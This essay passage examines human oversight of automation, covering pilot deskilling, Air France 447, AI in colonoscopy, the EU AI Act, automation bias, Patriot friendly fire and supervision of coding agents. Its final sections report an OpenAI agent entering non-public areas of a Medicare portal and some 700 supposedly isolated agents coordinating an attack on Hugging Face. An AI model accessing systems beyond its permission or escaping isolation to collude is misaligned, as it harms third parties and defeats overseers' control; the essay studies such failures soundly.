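Daydreaming may explain some of the errors. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on and about 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the differences in errors between pilots). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. Another possible explanation is that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

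### Air France 447

The hardest failure in the simulator was a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots kept following the false readings until they triggered the stall warning. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half of the pilots triggered the warning four or more times, although all but one eventually diagnosed the fault.

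A similar fault had already led to the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris and was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and one of the copilots took over and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

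Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speed readings, and he soon told his colleague several times to descend. The crew had working controls and the authority to use them, but the French agency that investigated the crash found that they never realised the aircraft had stalled (BEA, 2012). The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned it.

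The stall warning became misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

BEA named several contributing factors. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle faulty speed readings there. The shock of the event disrupted how they shared the work. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no cockpit display clearly showed this to the crew. According to the final report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" was part of the reason the copilot moved the controls so much.

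According to the investigators, the pilots in this crash lacked a skill they had never been taught. That differs somewhat from the explanation people often give, which is that the crash proves automation makes pilots forget how to fly. Automation probably made the gap in training easier to overlook, because autopilots normally fly the plane at that height.

This accident shows how a trained crew can fail to recover from a fault that at first gave them false speeds on the left-hand display for only 29 seconds. A single accident can't show how often crews fail in this way. Ice had blocked such probes on other flights, and an estimate would have to include the crews who coped. It also can't show whether less automation would have saved lives overall, since people flying by hand for a whole night make mistakes too. The simulator results add a little evidence, because they suggest that false speed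 readings confuse many experienced pilots, not just these two.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known recent study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. It covered 1,443 procedures that 19 doctors performed without the tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent overall, and it fell at all four centres. The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true change could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

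It is much less clear that the doctors had lost skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI tool was on or off depending on the date, so they also kept working without it. People with that much experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the change was in attention or effort, and doctors might reverse it faster than they could relearn a skill.

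AI may not have been the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

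Results from procedures that used the tool support his caution. In the second period, doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of these patients, which was better than they did without AI in the same months but no better than they had done without it earlier. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so one might expect doctors who had lost only their unaided skill to do better with the tool than they had before. A change in workload or in the mix of patients would have lowered the second-period rates both with and without the tool.

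Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had also grown used to AI and did worse than usual without it. Both explanations fit the numbers. A randomised trial could help decide between them, especially if some doctors never used AI.

It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The number of advanced growths, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per procedure. These growths are so uncommon that a study of this size could easily miss a real change.

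### Skills that people never acquire

Experienced endoscopists and pilots learned their work before they relied heavily on automation, but beginners may not get that chance. NASA slides on flying accidents separately list skills that have withered and general skills that pilots never really acquired. The difference matters for training because a refresher course can't restore a skill that a person never learned.

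Several experiments have tested whether AI help interferes with learning. In *How AI impacts skill formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards. Because the study tested how people first acquire a skill, we can't infer from it whether programmers who already know a library forget it when they use AI.

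In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, and then alone again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Help may not have caused all of the difference, because people who found the puzzles hard may have asked for it more. The paper suggests that the effect depends on whether the help replaces a person's own reasoning.

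A study outside the laboratory found a similar result, but only for some learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for patterns of practice that suggested AI use. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for major international contests. One possible reason is that people can qualify only if they have learned to work without AI, so the contests select those who use it to practise rather than to avoid practising.

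*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody yet knows how common this problem is. Companies can record how millions of people use AI at work, but these records mostly show workers applying skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether beginners learn, but only in small groups. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. An organisation could therefore look well prepared for years because its older staff can still take over, and find out that their successors can't only when the older staff retire.

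### Practice

Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough practice, because the pilot only follows the flight director's commands and does not have to read the other instruments. They recommend more flying without either aid, and even more frequent practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, perhaps on ordinary computers.

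Training for failures may help pilots little if they always practice the same ones. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three simulated failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar faults and does not prepare pilots for others.

Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists for treating variation in how people work as a defect to remove. It argues that few of their usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Training that makes every operator respond identically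 could therefore weaken their ability to deal with faults the designers missed.

### Keeping people involved

Designers can also leave people part of the task. In a simulated combat flight, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a version where the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This result fits the idea that choosing an action keeps people alert, though it comes from a single kind of task.

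Adaptive automation passes a task back and forth between person and machine to keep the person in practice and aware of the process. The results so far are disappointing. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people did a simulated control task while watching a gauge, with automation on for none, some or all of the session. The share of time with automation changed how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge, but it had little effect on their awareness or their performance on the main task. Those two depended more on how much the machine did while it was on.

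The handover itself can also cause problems. Bainbridge cited evidence that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

### Better displays and automatic shutdown

There is surprisingly little evidence that better displays help people take over, though they seem the most promising remedy for faults like the one on Air France 447, where the computers had information that the crew needed. Onnasch and colleagues found no such benefit across the experiments they analyzed, but they had too few studies to rule it out.

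Bainbridge had doubts about very good displays. People remember information better if they have to think about it, so an operator who can see the state of the plant at a glance may learn less about how it works. The operator may also be lost if an emergency disables the display. She recommended wiring the most important readings directly to the control panel and using computer screens for the detail. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because gradual failure is hard to notice.

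Bainbridge thought that where shutting down a process is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, so nobody needs to take over. Where a process can safely run for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is wrong. An aircraft in flight allows neither, so its crew need responses they have practised until they are automatic, which give them time to think. If a failure could develop within seconds and no automatic system could respond to it reliably, she advised against building the process unless the consequences of failure were acceptable.

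## Whether people with the power to override use it well

A judge given a computer's risk score has an easier job than a pilot whose speed readings have just failed. She has time to think, knows how to decide the case without the score, and can legally ignore it. Legislators in many countries rely on people in her position to catch automated systems' mistakes. That works only if they overrule the system when it is wrong and mostly accept its output when it is right.

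### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, mark exams or help decide who gets welfare benefits. Under the rule set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
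- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list largely overlaps with noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Requiring a *safe* halt also covers cases like the mine pump, where stopping the machine does harm.

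When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. If each person confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. But because they are judging the same match, they may both be fooled by the same misleading resemblance.

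Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers should catch, and overseers are only one of the Act's protections. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for these systems, including risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own EU safety rules. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, adds a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that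 public authorities use.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight depend on abilities that people do not have. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve each decision without reading it. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

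Green objected that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safer than they are. Most of the evidence on the first objection comes from experiments and the courts.

### Automation bias

A person who relies on a machine may miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, or may follow its advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call these omission and commission errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent.

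Police officers may be no better at this than students. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Article 14 asks that overseers be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. According to Green, training can reduce the bias without eliminating it, and the bias persists even when people are instructed to check the machine. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan also suggests that trained people remain susceptible. They recruited 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw ChatGPT advice without errors, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnoses scored about 73 percent on average in the group shown errors, against 85 percent in the other group.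 No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Explanations of the machine's reasoning are a popular remedy, but Green reports that they sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. He found better results when people had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the machine's.

### Judges who override risk scores

Green cites studies from several parts of the United States where judges received computer-generated scores estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges often overrode recommendations to release, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

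When a judge overrides an algorithm's bail recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the override was a mistake, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method for estimating this. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

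A judge may also override a risk score for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as that the defendant is the only carer for a small child. Such an override could look like a mistake in a study that counts only missed court dates and new arrests. This weakens the case against judges somewhat, though it would not excuse treating defendants differently by race.

The best evidence against Green's first objection comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. Unlike the students in the flight simulation, they were experienced, and they had the caller's account to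 compare with the score. Green mentions this study as an exception.

### When people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as Article 14 envisages. The results below are in Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations:

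| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but when the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding people usually made the results worse. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

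The averages combine experiments with very different results, and most of the tasks were choices from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people produced something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that result could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

These experiments predate most current AI systems. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a later trial, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This fits the last row of the table, though real patients' cases are not neatly summarized in advance. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so that row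 probably now covers many more tasks.

### When review is worth having

A conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. The reviewer reverses 60 percent of its errors, which corrects three answers, and 5 percent of its correct answers, which makes 4.75 wrong on average. Accuracy falls from 95 percent to 93.25 percent.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy |
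|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Reverses 60% of errors and 5% of correct answers | 3 | 4.75 | 93.25% |
| Reverses all errors and 5% of correct answers | 5 | 4.75 | 95.25% |
| Reverses 60% of errors and 2% of correct answers | 3 | 1.9 | 96.1% |

Catching every error would barely make this reviewer worth having. It helps much more to leave correct answers alone, because there are 19 times as many of them. In general, if the system is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer reverses a share *r* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers, review raises accuracy only when

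(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *f*

With *a* at 95 percent and *r* at 60 percent, *f* has to be below about 3.2 percent. Telling reviewers to override more often, as some of the guidance in Green's survey implies they should, could easily raise *f*.

The original reviewer would improve any system that is right less than about 92 percent of the time, but would lower the accuracy of a system that is right 99 percent of the time to 94.65 percent. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps its old review procedure may therefore benefit less than it expects, or not at all.

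The agency could also show the reviewer fewer cases. If the original system can pick out 20 doubtful answers that include four of its five errors, a reviewer who corrects and spoils answers at the original rates will, on average, fix 2.4 errors and spoil only 0.8 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 96.6 percent, and the reviewer has more time for each case.

All of this treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose the 100 questions are scans, and the system's five errors are all missed tumours. The correct answers that the reviewer reverses all belong to healthy patients, who then have an unnecessary second scan. The original reviewer finds three of the missed tumours but causes about five extra scans. Accuracy falls, but most patients would want the review. The review is worthwhile whenever correcting an error matters more than about 1.6 times as much as reversing a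 correct answer (4.75 ÷ 3).

We can also learn little about appeals from average accuracy. People who ask for a decision to be reviewed often know something the system does not. Under Robodebt, for example, the student knew she had truthfully reported earning nothing. An appeal like hers brings new evidence about a decision that is more likely than average to be wrong. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the money or knowledge to complain. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it isn't a reason to abolish them.

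### The Patriot shootdowns

Average accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to an error rate of about 0.005 percent per flight. But the Patriot made only 11 engagements, and nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

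*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the crews came to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step, so crews used automatic mode against them.

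On 22 March the crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen, after the system misidentified it as a missile that homes in on radar. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed without anyone noticing, and that vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

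Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's response ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

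The officers in both cases had the authority to stop the launch and working controls. In the first case, the crew had no reason to doubt the machine, and in the second, the officer did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. Hawley blames the Army for cutting training and using less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also acknowledged that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of the airspace had atrophied.

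Hawley had warned of such accidents in 1992. The rules already required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience officials thought a person sitting at the console was enough. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, although there is often too little time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. The restriction did no harm in 2003 because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop, but in a different war, a check that would have saved the F-18 might let several real missiles through. Hawley still supports highly automatic operation against a mass attack, when operators could not keep up.

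### The moral crumple zone

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to what the board proposed. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it.

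One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error". The operators had turned off the emergency cooling, but managers had known for weeks about the recurring clog that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The managers had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, to save time and money. News coverage mostly left out the managers and the designers of the control room.

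Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone before the crash, so she deserved some of the blame, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Elish's idea helps explain why blame tends to fall on the operator, but people still have to judge how much of it is fair in each case.

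Green thinks human oversight policies make it easier to shift blame onto the people who use a system. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use such a system.

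### Does a weak safeguard make things worse?

Green's second objection is that human oversight helps agencies justify systems they should not use. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court knew about the program's possible errors and biases, but it relied on judges to use their discretion and required that a list of concerns accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that a score must change some sentences to improve sentencing, and that a score never allowed to change any is useless.

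Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited however accurate the system was. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether they could, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would monitor their overrides afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

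Some of Green's critics accept much of his evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight imply that an organisation can improve oversight by choosing suitable people and giving them real power and information. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and guard against this with measures such as limited terms and collective decisions.

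Green accepts that better design would help but doubts it can solve the problem. Like Bainbridge, he thinks people will struggle to check a machine that their employer adopted because it outperforms them. The evidence supports him when the reviewer and the machine use the same information, but less so when the reviewer has a source the machine lacks, as the hotline staff did. Such a reviewer can help just by recognising some of the cases the machine is bound to get wrong, even if the machine predicts better overall.

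Public approval, the last step in Green's proposal, may do less than he hopes. The Dutch parliament had given SyRI a legal basis, and voters often support tough measures against welfare fraud. The requirement to test a system first looks more useful. Australian officials could have tried Robodebt's averaging on a few hundred old cases where they already knew the fortnightly earnings, and they would have seen the false debts before anyone received a bill.

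## Whether people can still redirect AI agents that work for hours

An AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of small actions before it produces a result, whereas a judge who overrules a risk score has only one output to consider. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the most capable model it had measured succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though the agent may need far less time.

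An agent is easier to redirect than a steam engine in one way. A steam engine's governor has no setting for a different goal, such as saving fuel, but a user can type a new goal in plain English while an agent is working. The user still has to notice that the agent needs a new goal, understand what it has done so far, have the authority to change its course, and act in time.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

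The most detailed figures on everyday supervision come from Anthropic, which sells agents. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking and interrupt it when they want to.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for new users.

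In Baum and Laux's terms, these users exchange a gate for a switch. Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching, and argues that good oversight requires being able to step in when it matters rather than approving every action. That is plausible, but the rise from 5 to 9 percent is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because refusing an action at the approval prompt is also an intervention but doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose a beginner refuses an action in 10 turns out of 100 and interrupts in another 5, while a veteran sees no prompts and interrupts in 9. The veteran interrupts more often but intervenes in only 9 turns, compared with the beginner's 15.

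Users may refuse AI agents' permission requests often enough to matter. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, users approve 93 percent of these requests, which would mean they turn down about one in fourteen.

Intervening less may also be reasonable, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures cover only the times users stepped in, so they can't show whether users have lost control. That would require counting the mistakes users missed.

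Approving fewer actions and interrupting more often is a different kind of control, one that depends much more on noticing problems. If a person interrupts late, the harm depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, such as sending emails to customers.

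People seldom interrupted Claude Code to redirect it, and only 5 percent of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Users seem able to give an agent new goals, but they mostly want it to do better at the original one.

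Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

The agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This is roughly how an uncertain machine should behave in the off-switch game, but in both cases an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

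Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures. Claude sorted the interactions into categories, and privacy rules kept the company's researchers from reading the underlying data. The study covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions in its broader sample were software engineering.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, commented in August 2026 on Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces step-by-step approval by the user. He thought it better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they tire of it and stop reading. He also noted that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of the cases he was discussing. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider redirects the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

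### When a company's output doubles

At most software companies, a colleague is supposed to review each code change as a second check before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this check at a medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed each month. The company supplied data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes but took no part in the analysis.

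The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The cost fell on the reviewers:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

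AI accounted for only part of the increase. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, using AI had raised a developer's output by about 46 percent by April 2026. Some of their other methods gave smaller figures, and developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

People reviewed more changes than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers. For every 100 changes before, of which people reviewed about 89, there were now 310, of which people reviewed about 211. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

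The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is decent evidence that code quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because these measures don't cover undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain.

Reviewing also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, which a count of reversals can't measure. A company could keep its error rate steady for years while fewer and fewer of its staff understood its software. Similarly, the firm in Gan and Gan's model caught nearly every error until its automatic checker failed. Staff who no longer understood the software could still redirect it by asking an agent to rewrite it, but they would rely on that agent or another AI tool to tell them whether the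 new version did what they wanted.

Skipping some reviews may be sensible if the company can reliably pick out the riskiest changes, as the agency does when it sends only doubtful cases to its reviewer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a minority of heavy users may explain it. Among the contributors whose work was the most automated, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

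*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. For changes people made without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

### The Medicare portal

These reviewers at least know there is something to review. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the company had no record of it for nearly two months.

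Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, it got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

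OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It therefore took OpenAI up to 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to notify the agency.

The government then caused further delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the problem nine days after the email arrived, which was three months after the breach.

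In Wiener's terms, the person in charge had a working switch but no information. The agent took about an hour, so only an automatic safeguard or someone on duty could have caught it in time to stop it. Noticing sooner would still have helped, because anyone else who found the weakness could have used it until the agency learned of it and began repairs in September.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained of OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. He was right to raise both issues, because the government had as much reason to monitor its website as OpenAI had to monitor its agent, and neither noticed the breach at the time.

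Outsiders have confirmed some of this account. Services Australia verified the weakness, and the released emails establish the dates in September. The claim that the agent opened no patient records rests mainly on OpenAI's own review, although Albanese said the available evidence pointed to no broader compromise of the network. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That suggests the Medicare portal case was not isolated, though it does not show how serious the others were.

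### Twelve hundred agents in five days

A larger incident followed within three weeks, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

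That is more than nine messages a minute. Someone reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would have needed eight days to read them all, but the episode lasted about five.

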